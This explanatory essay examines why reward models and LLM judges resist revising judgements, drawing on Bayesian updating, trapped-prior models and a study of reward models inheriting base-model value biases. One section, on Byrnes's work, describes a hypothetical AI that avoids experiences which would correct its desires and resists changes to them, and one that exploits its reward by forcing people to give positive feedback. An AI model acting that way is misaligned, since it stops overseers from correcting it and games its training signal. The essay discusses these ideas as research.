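# Why reward models and automated judges resist revising their judgements

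## Reward models, automated judges and what revising a judgement means

Reward models and automated judges score the output of other AI systems. A reward model is a neural network that developers train on human or AI preferences to score outputs. They then train another model to produce outputs that score higher. An automated judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to give a verdict or score on another system's output. Developers rely on both because human raters are slow and expensive, and a single training run can require hundreds of thousands of ratings.

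Reward models and automated judges both make mistakes, and some of these mistakes persist despite evidence against them. This persistence is not always a fault, because a judge that changed its verdict after every objection would be useless. We therefore need a standard for when an evaluator should revise its judgement, and the usual one comes from probability theory. It is easier to apply once we know what these evaluators compute and how they receive evidence.

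### How a reward model scores an answer

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. The training data for a reward model therefore consists mostly of comparisons: a labeller reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns such choices into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

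Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead gives A a 73 percent chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95 percent. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction.

Training adjusts the network's weights to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives the penalty for each pair as −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.05 when the network ranks a pair correctly by three points and 3.05 when it ranks the pair wrongly by the same margin. A new label therefore produces the strongest correction where it contradicts a confident score, and no term in the formula protects old preferences. If reward models keep old preferences despite new labels, the cause must be outside this formula, for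 instance in the network they start from.

That starting network is usually a large language model. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia's engineers took Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, and added a linear layer on top of its last hidden layer so that it produces a single number. They trained it for one pass over human preference pairs, which they found worked better than longer training. The single number combines many influences. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on training with human feedback, lists among them helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface the annotator used.

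Not every reward model works this way. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models with a scoring layer from generative reward models, which write their assessment as text, and from implicit rewards, which use the probabilities of the model being trained in place of a separate evaluator.

### Automated judges, and where developers use each

A typical automated judge works from a template. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), the template for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, has slots for the question, the correct answer and the answer to grade. GPT-4o does the grading. The same model and template also supply the reward in training, which is 1 if the judge finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise. *Rubricon* (2026) similarly uses one judge for training and evaluation. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scores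 health answers against written rubrics, on 1,204 prompts during training and on 500 held-out prompts afterwards. The rubrics differ between the two stages but the judge is the same, so a consistent error in how it reads answers could affect training and go undetected in evaluation.

According to *CDRRM* (2026), the practice spread from chat benchmarks to reasoning and safety. Yet researchers had already found that judges' verdicts were biased by the position and length of answers and were inconsistent when assessments were repeated.

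Developers of language models now draw rewards from several sources. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists a program that checks the response, a judge that scores it against rubrics, and a preference reward model. The last remains attractive for open-ended tasks, where no program can verify the response. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a project that used both a judge and a reward model. To train for chat quality, the engineers used a generative reward model, which compared each response with a fixed response from another company's model. To train for reasoning, they had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an off-the-shelf language model, check answers in mathematics and science. Training ran for 80 updates of 4,096 responses each, 95 percent of them in those subjects, so the judge gave roughly 300,000 verdicts. If it consistently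 made a particular mistake, each instance would push the trained model in the same direction.

Reward models and automated judges are also becoming more alike. Nvidia's December 2025 recipe used the scalar reward model just described, but *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), three months later, used a generative one. Given a conversation and two candidate responses, a generative reward model reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each response, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the pair. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several earlier works for the claim that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping scalar reward models from that system's training.

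The merger affects how well experimental findings apply to reward models. Most experiments on revision test general-purpose language models that read text and write an answer. A generative reward model also reads text and writes an answer, so the findings apply to it fairly directly. They apply less well to a scalar model, which returns only a number and cannot hold a conversation.

### Two places where evidence can arrive

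An evaluator can receive evidence in training, as new preference labels that can change its weights. It can also receive evidence in context, when someone adds material such as a reference answer, a tool result or a counter-argument to its input without changing the weights.

A frozen reward model learns nothing between retrainings. Suppose users discover that a model's confident medical answers are wrong, and that the reward model scores such answers highly. Those scores will stay the same until someone turns the users' complaints into labels and retrains the reward model. A developer could instead paste the complaints into the input, which might change the score, but only for that input. Similarly, if an automated judge outputs a correction in one exchange and is then given the same answer in a new one, it starts from the same weights and may well make the same error.

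Freezing an evaluator may not be a mistake, though. Lambert notes that human preferences drift during and after labelling, which is a problem for anyone who collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly. But some judgements can stay accurate. In an experiment reported in *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the only reward came from a frozen critic, a network that estimates whether an attempt will end in a correct solution. The critic's ability to rank correct attempts above incorrect ones showed no significant decline over 310 training steps, even though the model being trained changed. Because the critic predicted correctness, which has a fixed answer, the result is weaker evidence about models of human taste.

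Some developers update the evaluator during training. In DeepSeek-V4, one network both writes answers and judges them, and training improves the two abilities together. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model receives a small update at every training step. For each prompt, the method labels the response with the highest reward score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. The reward model also receives feedback from the model in training, but the labels come from its own ranking. Its weights therefore change constantly without any outside label to correct a wrong ranking.

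### The standard: prior odds times likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem gives the standard for good revision. It needs two quantities. The prior is what the evaluator favours before it meets the evidence, here in the form of odds. The likelihood of a hypothesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* explains, expresses how strongly that hypothesis predicts the data. Dividing one likelihood by the other gives the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Then

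posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a judge gives odds of 19 to 1 that an answer is right, a probability of 95 percent. It then receives independent findings against the answer one at a time, such as a failed test, a contradicting source and an error in the derivation. Each finding is four times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right, so each divides the odds by four.

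| Findings against the answer | Odds that it is right | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| One | 4.75 to 1 | 83% |
| Two | 1.19 to 1 | 54% |
| Three | 0.30 to 1 | 23% |

After two findings, the judge should still call the answer right, but barely. Someone who saw only its verdicts would conclude that it had ignored both findings, even though it had moved from near certainty to roughly even odds. An unchanged verdict is therefore poor evidence that a judge isn't revising its judgement. Testing for that requires checking the probabilities, or adding evidence until the verdict should have changed.

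The same arithmetic measures how far a judge falls short. If the first finding should divide the odds by 4, but the judge lowers them only from 19:1 to 12:1, it has divided them by about 1.6.

The findings must be independent for this standard to apply. If the contradicting source merely repeats the failed test, it adds nothing, and a judge is right not to count it again. The standard also covers only the update. It takes the prior odds of 19 to 1 as given, so a judge can meet it even if it should never have had that prior.

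Reward scores fit the same scheme. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the first answer wins, so odds of 19 to 1 correspond to a lead of 2.94 points. A finding that quadruples the odds that the other answer is better should reduce that lead by 1.39 points.

### What a judgement predicts, and what stands behind it

Odds of 19 to 1 can be based on a little evidence or a lot. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the content of a belief from its weight. The content is the prediction or verdict the belief gives now. The weight is the number of new observations the current prediction counts for when contrary evidence arrives.

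Their example is a coin with an unknown chance of heads. An observer who begins with every possible chance equally likely, and who then sees k heads in n tosses, should predict heads on the next toss with probability

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

An observer who has seen one head in two tosses gives the next toss a 2/4 chance of heads, and one who has seen twenty heads in forty gives it 21/42. Both predictions are 0.5, so the two beliefs have the same content. If the next ten tosses all come up tails, the first observer has seen one head in twelve tosses and should predict 2/14, or 0.14. The second has seen twenty in fifty and should predict 21/52, or 0.40. Both have updated correctly on the same ten tosses, but the first has moved more than three times as far as the second.

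An evaluator that revises its judgement little may have a lot of evidence behind it, but its current score doesn't show whether it does. Two reward models may both put answer A ahead by 2.94 points, one after thousands of consistent labels on similar answers and the other after a handful, and only their responses to further evidence will show the difference. Language models complicate this, because how much their judgements resist revision need not match the evidence they were given. Li and colleagues tested open-weight models, none of them reward models, and found that this resistance depended more on the form of the evidence than on its amount.

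### Hysteresis

Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so a judge that follows the odds rule should reach the same judgement whether it reads the favourable findings first or last, provided the findings are independent. Hysteresis is a particular failure of this property, in which the order of the evidence makes the judge switch verdicts at a different point in each direction. For example, as faults are added to an essay one at a time, a judge might change its verdict from good to bad at the seventh. If the faults are then removed one by one in the same conversation, it might return to "good" only when three are left. Its verdict on an essay with four, five or six faults would then depend on whether faults were being added or removed.

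Pearl (2013), in *Distributed Revision of Belief Commitment in Multi-Hypotheses Interpretation*, gives a reason to expect that any system that commits to an explanation will resist revising it. A degree of belief changes smoothly with each new piece of evidence, but a categorical explanation is coherent as a whole, which suggests that a lot of refuting evidence would have to accumulate before anyone revised it. The revision would then probably change the explanation's whole content, not just its plausibility. Verdicts are commitments in this sense, while scores are closer to degrees of belief.

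Experiments have found considerable order dependence in language models. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models judged legal disputes, and reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the conclusion in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the model. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a more controlled test, which places the same piece of scientific evidence at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 among ten items and fills the other slots with identical neutral padding. A model unaffected by order would give the same probability in all four cases. The classifier departed furthest from this, and it was the only system in the comparison that did not state its probability in text. This is weak evidence that scalar evaluators are also sensitive to order.

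Neither experiment establishes hysteresis. A test for it would have to strengthen the evidence for a verdict, then weaken it, and compare the points at which the judge switches. Order effects alone are not enough, because a judge that always overrates the first thing it reads would also show them, without being committed to any verdict.

### Telling resistance from its lookalikes

Resistance means revising a judgement less in response to relevant evidence than a stated standard of good updating requires. The definition covers mild cases, such as the judge that stops at 12 to 1, and the extreme case of a trapped prior, which is so strong that it biases how the evaluator interprets new evidence. It excludes justified firmness, where the standard calls for little revision, and evaluators that never perceived the evidence or perceived it but could not act on it. From outside, all of these cases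 look alike because the evaluator was given evidence and its verdict did not change.

Suppose a user tells the judge at 19 to 1 that the answer is wrong but gives no reason. This objection is weak evidence because the user objects to wrong answers only slightly more often than to right ones, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. The odds should fall to roughly 16 to 1, and the probability from 95 to 94 percent. The judge should therefore keep its verdict, and reversing it would be a mistake even if it looked open-minded.

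A judge may keep its verdict because it cannot read the new evidence. Suppose a tool returns a screenshot of a failed test, which is strong evidence against the answer, but the resolution is too low for the judge to make out the text. The unchanged verdict then doesn't show how firmly the judge held it. An evaluator can check for this by asking the judge to transcribe the screenshot, then giving it the same result as plain text. If the verdict now changes, the judge had kept it because it couldn't read the screenshot.

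Models can similarly fail to use information in text that is fully legible. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) reports that information about how reliable a source had been could have little influence when it was part of a narrative, but could begin to count once the researchers restated it explicitly at the point of judgement, without adding any new observation. Anyone who had tested those models on the narrative alone might have mistaken this failure for a stubborn prior.

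A judge's inability to act on what it notices can show up as a gap between its reasoning and its verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures whether a judge's written critique agrees with the verdict that follows. If the critique identifies the failed test but the verdict is "correct", this suggests that the judge noticed the failure but did not act on it. The answer format alone may cause this, because a judge that can answer only "correct" or "incorrect" cannot report that its confidence fell from 95 to 54 percent.

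The last case is a judge that rejects a correct reference answer. The judge puts the odds that an answer is right at 19 to 1, but the reference in its input contradicts that answer. Suppose one reference in fifty is wrong. A contradiction is then about fifty times more likely if the answer is wrong than if it is right, so the odds should fall to 0.38 to 1, or about a 28 percent chance that the answer is right. This evidence is strong enough that the judge should reverse its verdict. The judge should also defer to the reference because its instructions were to grade against it, not to settle the question itself.

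The judge may instead be unable to follow a reference at all. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tests this by taking cases where the judge's own knowledge conflicted with the original reference and replacing that reference with one that matched the judge's knowledge. The judges then graded almost exactly as accurately as they did with original references. They could apply a reference, but failed when it contradicted what they had learned. A judge that passes this check and still rejects the correct reference is resisting the evidence.

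## How a belief can stop responding to evidence

A trapped prior is a belief that contrary evidence leaves as strong as before or even strengthens. This is worse than underweighting evidence, because a judge that gives every finding half its proper weight will still change its verdict if enough findings arrive. The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander set out the argument for trapped priors in 2021, using examples from phobias and politics. Critics correctly answered that nobody who follows Bayes' theorem could end up with a trapped prior, but several departures from the theorem do produce them, and some of these departures could affect AI evaluators.

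### The argument for trapped priors

Alexander starts from the premise that perception mixes raw input with expectation. If someone dyes a white wine red, many drinkers report that it tastes like red wine, and they do not notice a compromise between what they taste and what they see.

The next premise is that a strong enough expectation outweighs the evidence it is combined with. For example, a person with a severe phobia of dogs might have to spend an hour in a room with a calm Rottweiler. The dog wags its tail and whines to be played with, but the person hears the whine as a growl and is terrified the whole time.

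The last premise is that the person remembers the hour as another terrifying experience with a dog and counts it as fresh evidence that dogs are dangerous. But the terror came mostly from the fear they had brought into the room, so their earlier fear largely produced the experience that now reinforces it.

Suppose the person starts with odds of 19 to 1 that dogs are dangerous, and a calm encounter is four times as likely if dogs are not dangerous. Three calm encounters should lower the odds to about 0.30 to 1. But if the person experiences all three as threatening, and a threatening encounter is four times as likely if dogs are dangerous, the same encounters raise the odds to 1,216 to 1.

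Alexander thinks this explains why therapists had little success when they shut patients in with the animal the patients feared, and why gradual exposure works better. A photograph of a puppy causes so little fear that the patient can perceive it more or less as it is. He also argues that strong emotion makes trapping more likely but isn't required, since a slightly faulty rule for combining expectation with experience would be enough. He doubts any prior is completely trapped. Overwhelming evidence might still shift it, though most people will never encounter that much.

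### Does the argument count the prior twice?

The main objection is that under exact Bayesian updating, a strong prior can keep the odds of a claim low but can't turn evidence for the claim into evidence against it. The observer's earlier opinion has no effect on the likelihood ratio of a calm encounter. Someone who is almost certain that no polar bears live in California should become very slightly less certain on hearing of a sighting. Alexander's patient uses the prior twice, first to interpret the encounter and again when combining that interpretation with the prior.

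Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, describe the same mistake in a teacher who marks an unclear exam answer. The teacher may reasonably let their opinion of the student influence how they read the answer, but should not then treat the mark as further evidence of the student's ability. Rabin and Schrag also retell a story from the philosopher Karl Popper. In 1919, Popper told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler explained the case easily, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the experience was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had interpreted each earlier case based on the ones before it, then counted it as confirmation.

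A careful reasoner can avoid the mistake by keeping their verdicts separate from the evidence. They may use the prior to decide whether a particular dog was dangerous, but they update their view of dogs in general only from what the dog did. After meeting many friendly dogs, they can revise their verdict on the first one and decide that it was probably harmless too.

Defenders of the argument accept that exact updating doesn't make beliefs stop responding to evidence, but point out that neither brains nor computers can do it for realistic problems. One reply is that beliefs get stuck because of the approximations brains and computers use instead. A reasoner with limited memory may keep its conclusions and discard the observations behind them. Each conclusion already includes the prior, so if the reasoner later treats its conclusions as observations, it counts the prior again.

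Another reply is that the reasoner may not be considering the true hypothesis. Suppose someone has only two explanations for reports of polar bears, both of which assume there are no bears. In one, mistaken reports are rare, and in the other, people in the area often make them. Every new report favours the second, so this person may update perfectly each time and still never move towards believing in bears. They might look for a new hypothesis if the existing ones explained the reports badly, but "people make mistakes" explains them well enough. An automated judge could be in the same position if its template requires it to judge whether an answer agrees with the reference and has no option for reporting that the reference is wrong.

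The two replies call for different remedies. If the problem is a missing hypothesis, naming it should help, because the reasoner can then count the evidence in its favour. If the problem is double counting, the reasoner may already have considered the right hypothesis and needs to see the original observations again without its earlier conclusions. Some critics thought that neither reply described people well. They suspected that people avoid examining subjects that frighten them, which would explain why a belief sometimes weakens after a few quiet days without any new evidence.

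Economists have studied agents with a wrong or incomplete model of their surroundings. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) contrasts that work with a simpler way to miss evidence, in which an agent responds to a signal only if its likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 and the agent receives twenty independent findings, each with a ratio of 1.2. Their combined ratio is about 38, but the agent dismisses them one at a time and keeps its original belief.

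### Rabin and Schrag's model of misreading

Rabin and Schrag's model shows how much misreading it takes for a belief to get stuck. A reasoner starts with even odds between two hypotheses, one of which is true. Signals arrive one at a time, and each independently favours the truth with probability t, which lies between 0.5 and 1. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis the reasoner currently thinks more likely, they misread it as support with probability q. They always read supporting signals correctly, and they read every signal correctly when the odds are even. They don't know that they misread signals, and they apply Bayes' theorem correctly to the signals they think they saw.

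Consider a reasoner who currently holds the false view. A fraction 1 − t of the signals really do support it. The other signals contradict it, but the reasoner misreads a fraction q of them. The share of signals that seem to confirm the false view is therefore

(1 − t) + qt

This is more than half when

q > 1 − 1/(2t)

At t = 0.75, the threshold is one third. Below it, the reasoner sees more signals against the false view than for it and will eventually give it up. Above it, the reasoner sees more signals for the false view than against it, even though three quarters of the signals point to the truth.

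Take t = 0.75 and q = 0.5, so that 62.5 percent of signals seem to confirm the false view and 37.5 percent seem to contradict it. The reasoner's confidence depends only on the lead, meaning the number of confirming signals they have perceived minus the number of contrary ones. Each point of lead triples the odds, so a lead of five gives odds of 243 to 1. To escape, the reasoner needs a run of contrary signals that brings the lead back to zero. By a standard result on random walks, the chance that this ever happens from a lead of m is

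(0.375 / 0.625)^m = 0.6^m

Even with unlimited time, the chance of getting back to even odds is 60 percent from a lead of one, 8 percent from a lead of five and 0.6 percent from a lead of ten. The other 40 percent of reasoners with a lead of one never get back to even odds, and they become steadily more certain of something false.

When reasoners start from even odds, the first signal misleads a quarter of them, and 40 percent of those never recover, which is 10 percent of all reasoners. Some of the others return to even odds and run the same risk again, which raises the total to 7/52, or about 13 percent. A reasoner who starts with 75 percent confidence in the false view already has a lead of one, and has a 48 percent chance of permanent error.

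The table gives some of Rabin and Schrag's results for a reasoner who starts from even odds.

| Share of contrary signals misread (q) | Permanent error at t = 0.60 | At t = 0.67 | At t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.33 | 26% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 34% | 24% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 31% | 22% |

Errors are more common on the left of the table, where each signal is weaker. As t approaches 0.5, the threshold falls to zero, so even slight misreading can leave a reasoner stuck with a false belief. In one of their examples, the reasoner starts with 60 percent confidence in the false view, the signals are right 55.1 percent of the time, and the reasoner misreads a third of the contrary ones. The reasoner then has a nearly 80 percent chance of never overturning the false view. A large amount of weak evidence is as good as a small amount of strong evidence for an unbiased reasoner,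 but it can be much worse for a biased one.

The reasoner's stated confidence is also too high on average, because some of the support they remember was really opposition. In an extreme case, with t = 0.75 and q = 0.95, a reasoner who has perceived four signals for a hypothesis and three against it gives it a 75 percent chance, but an observer who knows about the bias should give it about 39 percent. Such cases are rare, and the reasoner's preferred hypothesis is still right more often than not. A reasoner who has only recently changed their mind, however, is probably too cautious, because the evidence had to overcome their misreading.

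### How far the model can be trusted

Rabin and Schrag take q as given and do not estimate it for any real reasoner. They also keep it constant, although people probably misread more evidence as they become more confident. They conjecture that letting q rise with confidence would not change their main results. They add that a reasoner who overlooked contrary evidence instead of misreading it would behave similarly, but the threshold for q would be higher. If the reasoner ignores a fraction q of contrary signals, confirming signals outnumber the contrary ones that the reasoner notices only when q is above 2 − 1/t, which is two thirds at t = 0.75.

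People seem to misread evidence in roughly this way. Rabin and Schrag describe a 1983 experiment in which Darley and Gross asked students to estimate a nine-year-old girl's reading level. Some students had information suggesting that she came from a wealthy family, and others that she came from a poor one. Their average estimates, in school grades, were 4.29 and 3.90. Other students received the same background information and also watched a video of the girl answering questions with mixed success. Their averages were 4.67 and 3.71, a gap more than twice as wide, although both groups saw the same video. The two groups differed only in what the experimenters had told and shown them about her background, which makes this better evidence of misreading than studies of people who already disagreed.

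The ambiguity of the girl's answers probably matters. Rabin and Schrag suggest that a teacher is less likely to misread the results of a multiple-choice test. *Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (2022) models a person who misreads only ambiguous signals while estimating a quantity such as the effectiveness of a vaccine. Suppose the true figure is 0.8, 30 percent of signals are ambiguous, and the person reads those as favouring their side 60 percent of the time. Their estimate settles at 0.74 if they lean towards the vaccine and 0.68 if they lean against it. The clear signals limit the error in both cases. A judge that can run a program's tests should therefore be less likely to get stuck on a wrong judgement than one that can go only by an essay's style.

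### A prior of zero, and a price on changing one's mind

A belief can also resist all evidence, even when the judge reads it correctly. If a hypothesis has a prior probability of zero, multiplying its odds by any likelihood ratio leaves them at zero. Evidence can overcome a very small prior, however. If the odds are a million to one against a hypothesis, ten independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, bring it past even odds. Language models give every possible next word some probability above zero, so they rarely rule anything out completely. Leaving a hypothesis out of the judge's template comes closer to giving it a prior of zero, because no evidence can make the judge choose it until someone changes the template.

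Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, propose that changing a belief has a price. In their model an agent chooses its new probabilities to maximise the usefulness of the belief minus λ times the distance from its old probabilities. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and λ is the conservatism parameter. Usefulness can include how well the belief explains the evidence and how much the agent likes holding it. In the simplest version the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to

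old probability × exp[(c + α × log likelihood) / λ]

Here c is how much the agent likes believing the hypothesis, and α is how much it cares about explaining the evidence. If it has no preferences and α is 1, the rule becomes

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^(1/λ)

Setting λ to 1 gives Bayes' theorem. At λ = 2, a finding that should divide the odds by 4 divides them by 2. The earlier judge, which moved only from 19:1 to 12:1, behaves as if λ were about 3. If it treats every later finding the same way, it will need seven findings in total to drop below even odds, instead of three. It will still drop below them eventually, because conservatism alone traps a belief only if λ is infinite.

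Preference is more dangerous. Suppose an agent likes believing that an answer is right, with c = 2 for that belief and 0 for its rival, while α and λ are both 1. A finding that should divide the odds that the answer is right by 4 instead multiplies them by e² / 4, or about 1.85, so they rise from 19 to 1 to 35 to 1. Each further finding of the same strength raises them again. A larger λ slows the rise but doesn't reverse it.

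Hyland and Albarracin recommend giving people new information in small steps because large changes of belief carry a high penalty. Their formula gives this advice little support. If it applies afresh at every step and the agent has no preferences, ten small findings lead to the same belief as one large finding of the same total strength. If the agent does have a preference, small steps make matters worse, because the preference shifts the belief ten times instead of once. Alexander's explanation of gradual exposure supports small steps better, since it depends on the patient misreading a photograph less than a live dog. Hyland and Albarracin simulated only single updates and did not test their model on people, so it is best treated as a way of describing resistance until someone measures the penalties it assumes.

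### Desires that avoid correction

Desires can become trapped too. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes considers a hypothetical AI that learns somewhat as a brain does. A fixed reward function scores what happens to the AI, and a learning algorithm keeps adjusting its desires to match those scores more closely, a process Byrnes calls sculpting. A desire can stop changing if the AI never has the experience that would correct it.

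An agent may deliberately avoid experiences that would change its desires. Byrnes, for example, has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. If he did smoke, his brain might find it rewarding and he would come to want cigarettes. An AI that understood its own training could do the same. This would protect the desires its developers intended from corruption, but it would also prevent bad desires from being corrected.

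Byrnes expects capable agents to have a reason to resist changes to their desires. Someone in a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is, because the campaign would then fail. He considers this a strong tendency that other desires can outweigh, and notes that people are often glad their desires have changed over the years.

Byrnes uses "trapped prior" for something else, which can happen even when the agent does not avoid the experience. Part of the brain learns to predict a bodily reaction such as alarm, and the prediction can set off the reaction. A person who expects to be alarmed by a garden spider is then alarmed, which seems to confirm the expectation. Nothing else in the brain signals that the spider is harmless, so the alarm may persist through thousands of encounters. This is close to Alexander's argument, with the prediction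 producing the evidence that should test it.

He regards such cases as exceptions. A mouse that has learned to expect cheese after a certain smell will usually unlearn this once the cheese stops coming. He thinks too much correction is also dangerous. An AI whose desires fit the reward function too closely will exploit the function's mistakes, for instance by forcing people to give it positive feedback. If its desires stop changing too early, they will depend on accidents of its training, and concepts such as "human flourishing" may lead it badly astray in new situations. He offers no way to avoid both problems.

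But choosing which evidence to look at doesn't always lead to error. In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026), an agent that favours certain sources of evidence to the right degree makes far fewer mistakes than one with a single unbiased source, because it selects informative evidence. Byrnes's agent, by contrast, selects experiences so as to learn nothing from them, and Rabin and Schrag's reasoner misreads the evidence it receives rather than selecting it.

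### Frozen judges, retrained reward models and learning agents

In a frozen judge, misreading can build up only within a single input. This could happen when the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Suppose it already rates an answer as probably wrong and describes an ambiguous step as a mistake. As it continues from that text, it may treat the word "mistake" as new evidence against the answer, which is the same double counting as the exam teacher's. The process ends with the verdict, so the judge never reaches the near certainty that Rabin and Schrag's reasoner can reach after unlimited signals. Omitted hypotheses are a more lasting problem because the template stays the same across inputs. The conservatism parameter can also measure how heavily a frozen judge discounts evidence, without implying that revision takes effort.

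Ordinary retraining protects a reward model from misreading because a person supplies the label and the reward model cannot reinterpret it. The standard training penalty also contains no λ. Developers do use a Kullback-Leibler penalty when they train with human feedback, but as Byrnes explains, it keeps the model being trained close to behaviour that people have approved. It does not hold the reward model to its old preferences.

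The protection disappears if the reward model helps to produce its own labels. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, a wrong ranking becomes a wrong label, which is equivalent to misreading every contrary signal. Developers could create a milder version of the problem by treating human labels that contradict the reward model as noise and discarding them. They would then resemble the reasoner who overlooks contrary evidence. At t = 0.75, they would have to discard more than two thirds of the contrary labels before the confirming labels outnumbered the contrary ones that remained.

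A learning agent's beliefs can stop responding to evidence in all of these ways, and the agent also influences which experiences it has. To avoid experiences deliberately, as Byrnes describes, an agent must understand how its training would change it. A similar gap in the evidence could arise without that understanding. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives low scores to answers that admit uncertainty, and the model being trained learns to stop writing them. If developers then collect new labels only on answers this model writes, labellers will never see the answers that would have exposed the mistake, and retraining the reward model will not correct it.

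## Reward models that keep their starting preferences through training

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models trained on the same labels often end up with different preferences if they started from different language models. Each kept some leanings of its base model, the language model whose weights it started from, through tens of thousands of preference labels. This is unexpected because people supply the labels in ordinary retraining, and nothing in the standard penalty favours a reward model's old preferences. The study used scalar reward models of the kind developers use in training, so the finding applies directly to those models. It is less clear why the leanings last, or whether the labels gave the models good reason to drop them.

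### Ten reward models and one-word answers

Christian and colleagues tested ten leading open models from RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models rank pairs of answers correctly. Four started from Google's Gemma 2 and six from Meta's Llama 3 family. Each model scored one-word answers to 54 versions of a question. Half asked for something good, as in "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half for the worst thing.

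The answers came from dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. One of these, the Big Two, sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). For each question, the researchers ranked the words by score and compared the median ranks of the two groups.

On the positive questions, Llama models ranked agency words higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. The effects were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The reversal matters because a model that scored "success" highly regardless of the question would have ranked it highly as both the greatest and the worst thing.

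A second dictionary, which covers five moral foundations, gave less clear results. On the positive questions, Llama models favoured words about authority and fairness, and Gemma models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference for care reversed reliably on the negative questions. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a general preference for certain words.

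The researchers also looked at the highest-scoring words in the two families' entire shared vocabulary. These words matter most because a language model in training moves towards whatever scores highest. On average, the top ten contained five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models. Both families favoured communion words, but Gemma did so more strongly. Averaging the scores of several reward models built on the same base would not remove this preference, because they would all share it.

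The ten models alone cannot show that the base model is responsible, because three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters while no Llama model has more than 8 billion, and the developers used different training methods. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the base models by recording the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. They found the difference in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions.

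They also compared the base models by treating one as if someone had trained it into the other. In theory, training with a reward multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by an exponential of its reward. The logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities therefore gives the reward that would turn one into the other, apart from a constant and a scale. A raw ratio exaggerates differences between words that neither model would ever use, so the researchers weighted it:

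score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's. If Gemma gives a word 10 percent and Llama gives it 40 percent, the score is 0.35. If the probabilities are one in a billion and one in a million, the score is almost zero, even though one is a thousand times the other. "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, so model size is unlikely to explain the difference.

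### The same labels on different base models

The researchers then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings for both. They trained one pair of models on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback dataset. Each run made two passes over its data, with 16 comparisons per update. After every 1,000 updates, the researchers saved a copy of the model and used it to score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary.

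In the Skywork run, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved copies, and then stopped narrowing. The labels moved the two models towards each other. The Gemma model raised its score for "choice" and lowered its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

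Christian and colleagues report that the ranks stabilised about a third of the way through the run's 9,578 updates. By then the models had seen about 51,000 comparisons and had not finished their first pass through the data, so they were still receiving new labels when the gap stopped narrowing. They were also still changing in other ways. At update 4,000, the Llama model ranked about one in eight pairs of tokens in the opposite order from its final version, and the Gemma model about one in thirteen.

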